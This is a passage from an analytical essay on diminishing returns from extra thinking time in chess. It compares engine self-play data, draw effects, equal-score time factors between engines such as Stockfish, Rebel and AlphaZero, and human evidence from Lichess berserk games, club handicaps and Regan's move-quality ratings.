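| Zevra 2.4 | 48% | 3.5 | 53% | 3.1 |

Fruit gained 121 Elo from the first doubling, about three times Stockfish 14's 38. But Stockfish 14 won 5.2 games for every loss, compared with 3.6 for Fruit. If Stockfish 14 had kept that ratio but drawn only as often as Fruit, it would have gained about 153 Elo. Its ratio is based on only about 26 losses in 1,000 games, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 8, and the difference from Fruit's may be due to chance. Still, if we ignore draws, there is no sign that the stronger engine benefits less from extra time.

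Draws do not seem to explain the whole decline, because extra time appears to become somewhat less effective in slower games even when draws are left out. In ten of the eleven engines, the win-loss ratio was lower at 8 against 16 seconds than at 1 against 2. Dragon 2.5 is the exception, but its ratio of 11.5 comes from about two losses and means very little. Some of the other ratios are also uncertain because the slower matches had fewer games, but ten declines out of eleven are unlikely to be chance.

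### Gaviota and Houdini

Adam Hair's data on the engine Gaviota make a stronger case for draws. He matched copies that searched a fixed number of nodes per move against copies that searched twice as many, and calculated the difference with and without draws. These are some of the results he posted in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*:

| Nodes per move before doubling | Elo gained, with draws | Elo gained, without draws |
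|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 194 | 265 |
| 4,000 | 178 | 260 |
| 8,000 | 165 | 263 |
| 16,000 | 152 | 253 |
| 32,000 | 146 | 254 |
| 64,000 | 126 | 234 |
| 128,000 | 124 | 245 |

The ordinary Elo gain fell by 36%, but the gain without draws fell by only about 8%. Gaviota went from about 4.6 wins per loss to about 4.1. These figures imply that the share of draws rose from about 21% to 44%, which accounts for most of the decline in the ordinary gain. Hair called the decline an artifact of the way draws enter the rating, but his numbers include a small decline that draws can't explain.

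Hair also noted that Laskos had found a ratio of about 4 for Houdini. Laskos at first thought this ratio fell with more time, after fitting the Houdini 3 results with the formula 1 + 1/(ax + b), where x measures the search time or nodes. That formula must fall toward 1 as x grows, and a ratio of 1 would mean no advantage. Laskos later used a more flexible formula that can level off at any value, and concluded that the ratio was roughly constant at longer times. The choice of formula may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

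### Should a rating count draws?

H. G. Muller's objection to Elo at high draw rates goes further than Hair's. In Laskos's thread, he compared two hypothetical matches. In the first, the stronger player wins 9.9% of the games, draws 90% and loses 0.1%. In the second, it wins 10.9%, draws 88% and loses 1.1%. The stronger player scores 54.9% in both, which is a lead of about 34 Elo. But the weaker player is about eleven times as likely to win a game in the second match, and Muller thought it misleading to give both matches the same rating difference.

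Sven Schüle disagreed, saying that the two matches differ in only 20 games out of 1,000 and that two players who nearly always draw can reasonably be called nearly equal. Don Dailey, one of Komodo's authors, accepted that a perfect player might be vastly superior "in some abstract sense" to an engine that rarely lost to it. But he thought that a rating measures performance and that the perfect player would still score only a little over half.

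Schüle and Dailey are right about what a rating predicts. An estimate of how many points extra time will win should count the draws, because they remove most of the extra points. Muller's objection matters more when people use Elo to judge how much better the moves have become, because a small gain at a high draw rate is weak evidence that the moves barely improved.

One remedy is to rate engines by wins and losses alone. Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, suggested treating a draw as an unfinished game and replaying until someone wins. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo, called this system WILO and said that rating gains measured this way don't shrink with more thinking time and may even grow. He posted no data, and Schröder's matches suggest a modest decline.

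Schröder posted a rating list without draws in the same thread. Stockfish 13 came first with 1,157 wins and 46 losses, about 450 points above Stockfish 11. Kaufman inferred from the list that the switch to a neural network had added about 350 points to Komodo. But few games remain once testers throw out the draws, especially in slow games on powerful computers, so a handful of losses can change a rating a lot.

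Another remedy is to start games from positions that are harder to draw. Muller compared starting from a balanced position to giving one side an extra queen in a game without draws, where the result would be so predictable that it would reveal almost nothing about the players' skill. He thought chess testers should start from positions on the border between a win and a draw, where even a slightly better move can change the result. Stefan Pohl has published sets of such openings, and Kaufman estimated that doubling the Elo differences they produce gives roughly the WILO figure.

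He also proposed the Armageddon rule, which removes draws by counting each one as a win for the side that starts at a disadvantage. Draws would count as wins for White if it started without its c2 pawn, and for Black in Pohl's openings, which give White a clear advantage. Blass objected that this is no longer quite chess, and that programmers could tune their engines for the new rule.

In the Stockfish project's matches under the normal rules, Stockfish 14's gain per doubling also fell much less with unbalanced openings than with balanced ones.

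### A version of chess with few draws

Fog of War chess is a way to look for diminishing returns where draws are rare. In this variant, players see only the squares their own pieces could move to, and they win by capturing the king. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4. They also doubled Obscuro's thinking time eight times, and at each step they had it play 10,000 games against a copy with half as much time.

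| Seconds per move | Score against the half-time copy | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 56.4% | 9% | 1.33 |
| 1/4 | 56.5% | 12% | 1.35 |
| 1/2 | 56.7% | 15% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 54.0% | 16% | 1.21 |
| 2 | 53.7% | 16% | 1.19 |
| 4 | 52.3% | 15% | 1.11 |
| 8 | 52.4% | 15% | 1.12 |
| 16 | 52.3% | 16% | 1.12 |

The first doubling added about 44 Elo and the last about 16. The standard error is about 3 Elo, so sampling noise doesn't explain the drop, although the gains from the last three doublings are too close together to show any further decline. Draws can't be the main cause, because they never exceeded 16% of the games. Without them, the gain falls from 49 to 19, almost the same proportional decline, so extra search does become less effective in this game.

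Ordinary chess might behave differently because it has no hidden information, which limits what extra time can do. Obscuro keeps track of every position consistent with what it has seen, often a very large number, and reasons about a random sample of no more than a few hundred. More thinking time can't reveal where the hidden pieces are. Good players must also choose some moves at random, because a predictable opponent is easy to exploit. Luck therefore decides some games between strong players, which pulls the win-loss ratio towards 1. The experiment shows that returns can diminish without draws, but not how much they would in ordinary chess.

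### Does the curve have a ceiling?

If the gains keep shrinking, they may add up to a maximum rating that no amount of time can exceed. A member called Ajedrecista estimated one for Komodo 9.3 in the thread by fastgm. He added up the gains to get Komodo's rating after each doubling, converted those totals into expected scores against the original 10+0.1 copy, and fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that rises and then levels off. With n as the number of doublings, it is

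score = 0.9931 × exp(−0.665 × exp(−0.641 × n))

As n grows, the last part approaches 1 and the score approaches 99.31%, which the Elo formula converts to 863 points above the starting strength. Komodo had already gained 766 points after eight doublings, so it would have less than 100 left to gain. The curve predicts 33 points from the ninth doubling, 20 from the tenth, 11 from the eleventh and 7 from the twelfth.

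But the figure of 863 depends heavily on the choice of 99.31%. Ajedrecista first let the score rise to 100%, which puts no limit on the rating, but that curve gave Komodo 961 points after eight doublings instead of 766. He then calculated a limit from each of the eight data points and averaged the results, a choice he called random. Near 100%, tiny changes in the limiting score make a large difference in Elo. A limit of 99% would put the ceiling at 798 points, and one of 99.9% at 1,200. The scores are also calculated, since no match pitted the longest thinking time against the shortest.

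The ceiling depends on the formula. Over the whole Komodo series, each gain was on average about 86% of the one before it. If that ratio held forever, the remaining gains would total about 320 points, and the ceiling would be close to 1,090. Ajedrecista's curve also falls faster at the end than the actual gains. It gives 67 and 50 points for the last two doublings, while Komodo gained 59 and 51.

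People have nevertheless used the curve well beyond the tested range. In 2020 Kurt Lanc, another poster in fastgm's thread, used it to compare fast games with the classical control of 40 moves in two and a half hours. He estimated that Komodo would be 249 Elo points weaker with five minutes plus three seconds a move than at the classical control, and 488 points weaker with one minute plus 0.6 seconds a move. The classical control allowed about two and a half times as much time as the longest control fastgm had tested.

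Estimates of the highest possible rating differ even more. Adding the remaining gain from Ajedrecista's curve to Komodo's CCRL rating of about 3260 gives a little under 3360. In the same thread, Laskos guessed that doublings would stop helping Komodo at about 3700 to 3800. Laskos had calculated from his Houdini 3 results that infinite time would add 1,640 points to that engine's CCRL rating, which put a perfect engine at 4810.

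### Laskos takes back his general claims

In November 2020 Martin Luzian pointed out in fastgm's thread that Stockfish 12 had already reached about 3700 on CCRL's blitz list and lost only 13 of 1,390 games. Laskos replied that he had to "backtrack" on his general statements about Elo per doubling, draw rates and the rating of a perfect engine. He wrote that the results depend on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws, and that "only in very well defined conditions such questions make sense."

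Laskos concluded that a perfect engine needn't have a fixed maximum rating. One that sets traps for imperfect opponents might beat them so often that its rating has no limit. A complete table of the correct result for every chess position would also play perfectly, but it might have a lower rating than some ordinary engines. If it treated all drawing moves as equally good, it wouldn't favor those that make the opponent's task difficult. Laskos imagined that such a table would never win with Black against Stockfish 12, while a later, imperfect Stockfish would win occasionally.

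Laskos still believed that returns diminish, but thought that people needed to define them better than by Elo and time alone. His warning also applies to attempts to divide the decline between draws and less useful search, because the answer varies from test to test:

| Test | Decline in ordinary Elo gain | Decline with draws left out or less common |
|---|---|---|
| Gaviota, 2,000 to 128,000 nodes | 36% | 8% |
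| Ten of Schröder's engines, 1 to 8 seconds | 31% | 21% |
| Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17 | 76% | 32% |
| Obscuro, 1/16 to 8 seconds | 64% | 61% |

The times and node counts are those before each doubling. The row for Schröder's engines uses averages and leaves out Dragon 2.5, and the Stockfish row compares balanced with unbalanced openings. Draws explain about four fifths of the decline for Gaviota, a little over half for Stockfish 14 and about a third for Schröder's engines. In ordinary chess, draws probably account for about half of the decline, with the rest coming from extra search becoming less effective.

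## How much extra time does a weaker engine need to match a stronger one?

Suppose one engine is 200 Elo points stronger than another when both have the same amount of time. We can increase the weaker engine's time until it scores 50%. The equal-score time factor is the weaker engine's time divided by its opponent's time at that point. A factor of 8, or three doublings, means the weaker engine needs eight minutes for every minute its opponent uses.

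The factor by which a weaker engine's thinking time must be multiplied to match a stronger one expresses their difference in skill as an amount of time. Draws shrink the Elo gap between the engines but don't change the factor at which they score 50% each, because a player scores 50% whenever it wins as often as it loses.

### Estimating the factor from a curve

If every doubling gained the same number of points, g, a gap of D points would take D/g doublings:

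factor = 2^(D/g)

An engine 200 Elo points weaker needs about 7 times as much thinking time to match the stronger one if each doubling gains 70 points. It needs 16 times as much if each doubling gains 50 points, and 1,024 times as much if each gains 20. The gain per doubling is in the exponent, so a small error in it makes a large difference to the time needed.

When the gains shrink, we have to add them up until they cover the gap. If each doubling gains r times as much as the one before, n doublings gain

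g × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

As n grows, this approaches g / (1 − r), the most rating that extra time can add. In fastgm's tests of Komodo 9.3, r averaged about 0.86, and the doubling from 640+6.4 gained 59 points. Extra time would then add at most about 420 points to Komodo's rating at 640+6.4. The table shows how many times more thinking time it would need to match opponents of different strengths.

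| Komodo's deficit at 640+6.4 | Doublings needed | Equal-score time factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 200 points | 4.3 | 19 |
| 300 points | 8.2 | 300 |
| 400 points | 20 | 900,000 |
| 450 points | no number is enough | infinite |

Fastgm tested only the first two of these doublings, so everything below the top row is extrapolation. How fast the numbers grow matters more than their exact values. Making up the first 100 points takes less than four times the thinking time, but going from 300 to 400 multiplies the time required by about 3,000. If the gap is larger than the total Elo that extra time can add, the weaker engine never reaches a 50% score.

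The factor also depends on the time control. At 10+0.1, where Komodo's first two doublings gained 144 and 133 points, it could make up 200 points with less than three times as much thinking time.

### Christiano's question

In July 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize for a measurement of this kind. He explained in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that he wanted to know how easily software improves, and chess has an unusually long and consistent record. But programmers write for the computers they have, so a new engine may be better partly because it suits a bigger machine, and that advantage wouldn't help on an old one.

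He therefore proposed two matches. In one, the old engine runs on the hardware of its time, and the new engine gets less and less computation until it no longer wins. In the other, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the old one gets as much computation as it needs to catch up. In an invented example, the new engine might need only 1% of the old hardware's computation, a factor of 100, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware's computation. Both factors would be 100 only if the two engines gained from computation in the same way.

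Christiano suggested matching Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, against a recent Stockfish. He preferred to exclude opening books and endgame tables, since some of the knowledge in them came from large computers. He promised at least $1,000 for any plausible version of the experiment and $10,000 for a clean and convincing one.

For *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke ran 10,000 simulated matches between Stockfish 8, slower versions of it and a series of older engines, and converted the node counts into the speeds of old processors. He estimated that Stockfish 8 would reach Garry Kasparov's rating of 2850 on a 100 MHz 486, a home-computer processor from 1994. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Hippke kept the engine's memory constant, which he admitted may be unrealistic for very old computers.

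A year later he revised the date in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, replacing general measures of processor speed with benchmarks of Stockfish 8 on old processors. He concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer of 1997. Ordinary PC programs reached that level around 2006, so the better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

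Even the later date is approximate. In Hippke's results, a rating of 2850 corresponds to about 80,000 nodes per move. By his benchmarks, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 would search that many in 13 seconds, while a player at a classical time control has two or three minutes per move. The ratings are a larger source of uncertainty, because he took Stockfish's from an engine list and Kasparov's from games against humans.

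### Fritz and Rebel

Christiano used Hippke's graphs to estimate how Stockfish 8 compares with Fritz. He thought modern algorithms would have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. But he didn't think the old algorithms could reach modern strength in practice, no matter how much hardware they had.

Nobody in this exchange tested the old Fritz. Hippke explains in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) that versions before 2001 can't communicate with today's testing software. He instead used Rebel 6, an engine of similar age that its author, Ed Schröder, had adapted for it. In an overnight match on equal clocks, Stockfish won all 1,000 games. This showed that Rebel was weaker, but the size of the gap can't be calculated when one side wins every game.

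Hippke then cut Stockfish 13's search until the two engines were about level. Rebel searched 16 million nodes per move and Stockfish 20,000, a factor of 800, or nearly ten doublings. On his laptop, Rebel took 21 seconds per move and Stockfish about a fortieth of a second. He later ran a longer match at equal speed on rented computers. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games and lost the rest, and he calculated a gap of 941 Elo, give or take 63.

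We can also estimate how much faster Rebel would have to run to match Stockfish, instead of slowing Stockfish down. Hippke estimated that Rebel gained 274 points from the roughly 200-fold increase in speed between a 1994 PC and a modern one, or 36 points per doubling. Even if the gain per doubling stopped shrinking there, Rebel would need 26 more doublings to make up 941 points, which means running about 70 million times faster. The 36-point figure comes from combining two rating lists and could be badly wrong, but even at 70 points per doubling, Rebel would have to run about 11,000 times faster.

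So no single ratio of search time captures the skill gap between Stockfish and Rebel. Stockfish can match Rebel's normal play with 800 times less search, but Rebel would need far more than 800 times its normal search to match Stockfish's normal play.

### Direct matches between newer engines

Hippke also found in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needs about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to score 50% against it, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Good home processors became about eight times faster over the same period, which added 189 Elo to Stockfish 3's strength. Better hardware therefore supplied three of the five doublings that Stockfish 3 needed.

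The games lasted 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected the result to hold in longer games, but other engines gain less from each doubling as thinking time increases, which suggests that the factor would rise.

Estimating the factor from ratings would have been much less reliable. Stockfish 13 is 379 points above Stockfish 3 on the CCRL list, and 631 points above it in the Stockfish team's matches between versions. At 70 points per doubling, Stockfish 3 would need 43 times as much thinking time to close the first gap and about 500 times as much to close the second.

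Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), matched AlphaZero against Stockfish 8 at a much slower speed, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. With equal time, AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6. It still won the match when its time was cut to a tenth of Stockfish's. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a news report on Chess.com, adds that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero. The time ratio that would produce an equal score is therefore somewhere between 10 and 30.

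AlphaZero's lead on equal clocks was only 52 Elo, because 84% of the games were draws. At the 70 points per doubling that testers often assume, Stockfish should have caught up with less than twice the time. Silver and colleagues ran the same test in shogi, or Japanese chess, against the champion program Elmo. AlphaZero won 91% of the games on equal clocks, a lead of about 400 Elo, and still won 46% with a hundredth of Elmo's time. The Elo gap was about eight times as large in shogi as in chess, but the time factor that offset it was only three to ten times as large.

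These factors measure time, not computation. Both programs had 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four of Google's neural-network chips. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish 60 million. When Stockfish had ten times as much time, AlphaZero therefore examined one ten-thousandth as many positions.

Which engine is more skilful can also depend on the hardware. AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a tenth of the time in 2018, but the same design would have lost to Stockfish on a home computer of the 1990s. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke put Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, at about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, a level that Stockfish 8 reached with half the computation. A large network runs so slowly on an old processor that it can evaluate very few positions.

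### A small network with more searches

Braun compared two networks that use the same kind of search, so most of the difference between them is in how accurately they evaluate positions. The full network has 6.3 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The small one has about 470,000, and he trained it on 20 million positions from the full network's games. The small network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the full network reached 3,114 with 10,000. The small network was therefore rated about 240 points lower even with ten times as many searches.

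How many would have been enough? We can look up how many searches each network needs to reach the same rating:

| Rating | Searches, small network | Searches, full network | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,697 | 10,000 | 300 to 550 | 20 to 30 |
| 2,873 | 100,000 | 800 to 1,600 | 60 to 130 |
| 3,114 | 2.3 million, or never | 10,000 | 230, or infinite |

The estimates are ranges because the full network earned a different rating against each of Braun's two Stockfish opponents. The middle row has some direct support. Against the same version of Stockfish, set to search 20,000 nodes per move, the small network scored 73 out of 100 with 100,000 searches and the full network scored 67 with 1,000.

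The last row is an extrapolation. If every further tenfold increase in searches added 176 points, as the last one did, the small network would reach 3,114 with about 2.3 million searches. If each increase instead added half as much as the one before, the network would gain at most 176 more points and never make up the remaining 241.

The small network completes each search faster, so the factor is lower when measured in time instead of searches. Braun gives no timing for this network, but he did time an earlier one of almost the same size. That network needed 850 searches to match its teacher with 64, about 13 times as many. In the time the teacher took for its 64 searches, the smaller network could complete only 186, which left it 166 points behind. It would have needed about 4.6 times the teacher's time to catch up.

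So a network with a thirteenth of the parameters was only about three times as fast, partly because managing the search tree takes time regardless of network size. If the later network had the same speed advantage, it would need about 35 times as much time to run 100 times as many searches.

Skill mattered at least as much when both sides had more time. Another of Braun's small networks was 176 points behind its teacher when each had 25 searches per move, and 258 points behind when each had 250. The better network chooses more promising moves to examine, so each of its searches is more useful.

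### Training in place of search

Computation spent on training can also replace thinking time during a game. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game without draws in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search, so a program with a tenth of the training had an equal-score factor of about 15. His boards had up to nine cells a side, smaller than those in normal play. The trade also stops once the better-trained program's search can't be reduced any further.

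Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues (2024) removed the search altogether in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate positions from 10 million games and trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict its evaluations. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, but only about 2300 against other programs. Later that year, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers reported in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that they had matched searchless networks of this strength with a thirtieth of the computation.

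Stockfish did the searching in advance, when it evaluated the training positions. The resulting network is fast, but it calculates the same move whether it has a second or an hour. Its equal-score factor against any stronger opponent is therefore infinite unless someone adds a search.

### Is a bigger brain worth more than a faster computer?

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, a post for the forecasting group AI Impacts, Grace (2015) wrote that a chess program gains 30 to 60 Elo from each doubling of hardware. She put the human gain from a doubling of brain size at about 300 Elo, based on a very rough calculation. If both figures were right, a program would need five to ten doublings, or 32 to 1,000 times as much hardware, to gain as much as a person would from a brain twice as large.

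Grace's figure of 300 points comes from a chain of estimates. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10% of the average, so a doubling is about 7 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Brain size has a correlation of roughly 1/3 with intelligence, so those 7 correspond to about 2 standard deviations of intelligence. To convert this to chess strength, Grace cites a figure of 300 points from Levitt's book *Genius in Chess*, though she calls the figure "unjustified". She adds that we would expect this figure if intelligence were responsible for half of the variation in chess performance, because two standard deviations of intelligence would then be worth one of chess strength, which is also about 300 points.

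Small changes to the inputs change the result a lot. Without the rounding, the same steps give about 350 points. A correlation of 0.2 between brain size and intelligence would give about 200. The phrase "half of the variation" is ambiguous. The calculation needs a correlation of 0.5 between intelligence and chess, which would explain only a quarter of the variance. If intelligence explained half of the variance, the correlation would be about 0.7, and the rounded answer would be over 400.

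More seriously, the calculation treats a correlation as an effect. People with larger brains may differ in other ways that help them think, such as health or nutrition in childhood. The calculation also extends a weak pattern among ordinary people to a brain seven standard deviations above average, which nobody has. Grace called the correlations problematic but suggestive, and left open whether human intelligence scales better.

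Even if 300 were right, it would measure the value of a larger brain, not of more thinking time. A brain of twice the size has more neurons working at once, which is closer to a larger network than to a faster processor. Braun's networks allow a rough comparison of size and search. The full network is 13.4 times the size of the small one, or 3.7 doublings, and is about 380 points stronger when both have 100,000 searches. That is about 100 points per doubling of size. The last tenfold increase in searches gained the small network about 53 points per doubling. The larger network also takes longer over each search and had different training, so this isn't a fair comparison of the gain per unit of computation. Still, size can add more strength than search in a chess program too, so such an advantage doesn't require any special property of human brains.

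### When time replaces skill

Extra time can replace skill when the weaker engine's search can find what the stronger engine's evaluation already detects. Suppose a good evaluation function scores a position as lost, although the loss of a piece is still 20 plies away. An engine with a worse evaluation has to search those 20 plies to reach the loss. At Komodo's rate of about two extra plies per doubling, that takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much time. If the loss is 60 plies away, it takes thirty doublings, or about a billion times as much.

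Extra speed therefore helps most in fast games between engines of similar quality. Many of the weaker engine's mistakes in these games have consequences only a few plies beyond its search, and 30 times as much thinking time can make up for eight years of work on Stockfish. In slow games, most of the remaining mistakes come from misjudging positions whose consequences are far away, and correcting them through longer search takes an enormous amount of extra time.

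Because chess is finite, even Rebel would need only a finite factor of extra time to match Stockfish if it had unlimited memory and never permanently discarded a good move. An infinite factor on a fitted curve means that extra time stops helping within the range the curve describes. In a real game, a factor of a billion would be just as impossible to provide.

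## How much better do humans play with more time?

Testers can play an engine against an identical copy with half the time, but they can't do this with a person. The human evidence comes instead from games in which one side accepted a time handicap, and from comparisons of people's moves in fast and slow games.

### Giving up half the clock on Lichess

In Lichess tournaments, players can "berserk", giving up half of their own clock before the game starts. *Fair time handicaps*, a blog post on the site, uses tens of thousands of these games to work out how much time a strong player should give up against a weaker friend. It includes only games in which the stronger player alone berserked and both players were rated between 1500 and 2300. It estimates the effect of the lost time from how far the stronger player's score fell below what the Elo formula predicts on equal clocks.

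| Full clock | Clock after berserking | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 155 Elo |
| 3 minutes | 1 minute 30 seconds | 168 Elo |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 293 Elo |

None of these games added time per move. A player who loses 155 points of strength would score about 29% against a previously equal opponent, and one who loses 293 points would score about 16%.

Players spend some of their clock time moving the pieces, which may explain why the last figure makes a doubling look worth far more when time is very short. If moving takes 20 seconds over a whole game, or half a second a move for 40 moves, halving a five-minute clock cuts the thinking time from 280 seconds to 130, slightly more than a halving. Halving a one-minute clock cuts it from 40 seconds to 10, which is two halvings. With this correction, the losses are 140, 141 and 146 Elo per halving of thinking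 time, almost the same at all three speeds. The 20 seconds is only a guess, and if moving takes 10 seconds, the losses become 148, 154 and 222. Even so, the one-minute result may reflect mouse speed more than thinking.

Another problem is that the players chose the handicap themselves. People who play well with little time are probably more willing to berserk, so the average player might lose more than 155 points. But some of those who berserk may not be taking the game seriously, which would make the loss look too large. The baseline is also slightly off. Berg found that lower-rated humans score slightly better than the Elo formula predicts, so the stronger player would probably have scored a little below the prediction even with a full clock.

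Players can also think during their opponents' turns, which reduces the handicap, so halving all their thinking time would lower their performance more. The blogger expected similar results outside the 1500 to 2300 range but didn't test this, so the figures are weak evidence about grandmasters.

The blogger and four friends then tried the handicaps over the board at 4+2 (four minutes plus two seconds per move). When a player rated 2217 had White against one rated 1969, the stronger player started with 1 minute 1 second and kept the two-second increment. The favourites scored 10½ out of 20, almost exactly the even result that the handicaps should produce. But with so few games, the handicaps could be badly wrong and still give that result.

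### Handicap tournaments in English clubs

Some English chess clubs give the weaker player more time to offset a rating gap. Empirical Rabbit's *Time Handicap Tournaments* (2012), a post on a chess training blog, compares the tables that four clubs use to split a fixed total time between two players. At three of the clubs, where the total is 60 to 180 minutes, the weaker player gets about twice the opponent's time for a gap of 200 Elo. The fourth club, Crowthorne, splits only 15 minutes and gives the weaker player four times the opponent's time for a gap of nearly 200 Elo.

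If these handicaps made the games even, a doubling would be worth about 200 Elo in the slower events and about 100 at Crowthorne. But the slower handicaps don't seem large enough to do that. One of the three clubs, Cowley, told the blogger that a highly graded player had "invariably" won its tournament over seven years, even though the strongest players sometimes had 5 minutes against their opponents' 55. This suggests that a doubling gains the weaker player less than 200 points, at least when the stronger player can think during their opponent's long turns.

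Crowthorne has adjusted its table over the years to give everyone an equal chance, so its figure of about 100 Elo per doubling may be more realistic. It doesn't hold for large rating gaps. For a gap of about 730 Elo, the club gives the weaker player up to 19 times as much time, which works out to roughly 170 points per doubling. The stronger player then has 45 seconds for the whole game, barely enough to move the pieces. The post gives no results from Crowthorne, so we don't know how even the games are.

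### Kasparov against several opponents at once

At the top level, the most disputed evidence comes from matches in which Garry Kasparov played several masters or grandmasters simultaneously. Vidulich and Tsang (2026) recount the dispute in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*. In the 1990s, Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon calculated that Kasparov performed at 2646 in these matches, compared with his ordinary rating of 2750. They thought this was a small drop given how little time he had per move. In their view, experts mostly recognize good moves from familiar patterns, which takes little time, and calculating ahead adds less.

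Barbara Montero replied that 104 points is a large drop. Van Harreveld and colleagues pointed out that a drop of that size would have moved the world's best player to around 60th place.

Kasparov kept most of his skill with less time, since a player rated 2646 is still far stronger than almost everyone else. But at full strength he would score about 65% against a player rated 2646, which is easily enough to decide a match between grandmasters.

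The Elo lost per halving of time depends on the number of boards. Someone playing four or eight opponents at once has about a quarter or an eighth of the usual time for each game, so a drop of 104 points would be 52 or 35 Elo per halving, much less than on Lichess. But the comparison is imperfect because Kasparov's opponents could go on thinking while he was at another board. The ratings are also uncertain, since even fifty games would leave a standard error of up to about 50 Elo.

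### Grandmasters in fast games

Researchers can't tell from results whether both players are playing worse, so they look at the moves themselves. In an early attempt, Calderwood and colleagues compared three masters with three club players, in blitz games and in games with 90 minutes for 40 moves. The club players made worse moves in blitz, while the masters seemed unaffected. But a chess expert had scored the moves by eye, and the scores didn't separate the masters from the club players even in the slow games, where the masters should have won almost every time. Since the scores missed such a large difference in skill, they could easily have missed the effect of time as well.

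Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess engine to find that grandmasters rated between 2530 and 2790 made more and larger blunders in rapid games than in classical ones. This result is hard to convert into an effect per doubling of thinking time, partly because Vidulich and Tsang describe the rapid games both as 15 minutes a game and as about a minute a move.

Vidulich and Tsang's own comparison has a much larger difference in time. In 1998 and 1999, the tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands had a blitz event alongside the classical one, and twenty grandmasters with an average rating of 2671 played in both. The classical games allowed about three minutes per move and the blitz games about 7.5 seconds, a factor of 24. Vidulich and Tsang matched each classical game with the blitz game between the same two players, giving 104 pairs.

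They used the engine Fritz 9 to compare every move after the opening with the move it rated best. If the best move would leave a player half a pawn ahead but the chosen move leaves the game level, the error is half a pawn. They counted every such error as a blunder, however small, and divided the total by the number of moves.

| Measure | Classical | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
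| Average size of an error | 0.98 pawns | 1.45 pawns |
| Expected error per move | 0.20 pawns | 0.38 pawns |

Eighteen of the twenty played worse in blitz. Cutting thinking time by a factor of 24 is about 4.6 halvings, so the expected error rose by roughly 15% with each halving, if the rise was steady.

The measure also tracks results, which is some evidence that it works. In the classical games, winners lost 0.15 pawns per move and losers 0.39. In blitz, winners lost 0.29, about twice as much, but could still win because their opponents lost 0.57. Most of the decline in play would therefore not show up in blitz results alone. Fritz 9 dates from the mid-2000s and its judgments are less reliable than those of current engines, although it scored both kinds of game.

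### From move quality to Elo

Kenneth Regan's method produces a rating from the moves alone, whereas pawns per move don't convert directly into rating points. He calls the result an Intrinsic Performance Rating. He trains a statistical model on games by players of known rating to estimate how often players at each level choose moves of a given quality. To rate a new set of games, he finds the model settings that best fit the moves. One setting describes how well a player notices small differences between moves, and another describes how consistently the player avoids large mistakes.

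An early version of the method, which Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, describes in detail, then calculates how large an error such a player would make on average in a fixed set of world championship positions:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

Regan measures error in pawns and gives it less weight when one side is already well ahead. An average error of 0.07 corresponds to a rating of about 2490. Perfect play corresponds to 3571, so no amount of thinking time could raise a player above that on this scale.

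In 2015 Regan measured how much lower the ratings were in fast chess. Moves in rapid games at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move were 240 Elo worse than in classical games, and moves in blitz games at 3+2 were 575 Elo worse, each with an error of about 25. If the classical games allowed 150 minutes for 60 moves, which he gives as the standard, we can work out the gain per doubling:

| Time for 60 moves | Doublings | Total gain | Gain per doubling |
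|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 25 minutes | 2.3 | 335 | 144 |
| From 25 to 150 minutes | 2.6 | 240 | 93 |

So humans seem to have diminishing returns too. Even if both of Regan's figures are off by 25 points in the directions that most narrow the gap, the gains would still be 123 and 103. Regan's figure for faster games is also close to the 155 from Lichess, although the methods have little in common.

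Move quality isn't the same as results, however. A player who avoids every risk can get a high rating from accurate but harmless moves, and Regan says his ratings may give too much credit for accuracy and too little for making the opponent's task difficult. The 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov shows how large this effect might be. Regan's 2012 calculations rate their play at 2588 in the first nine games and 3002 in the next twenty, almost all of which were draws. The players and the thinking time were the same, but the rating rose by over 400 points, more than the uncertainty in the estimates can explain. If people choose sharper or simpler positions in blitz than in classical chess, that choice may account for part of the 575 points.

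### Why slow moves are usually worse

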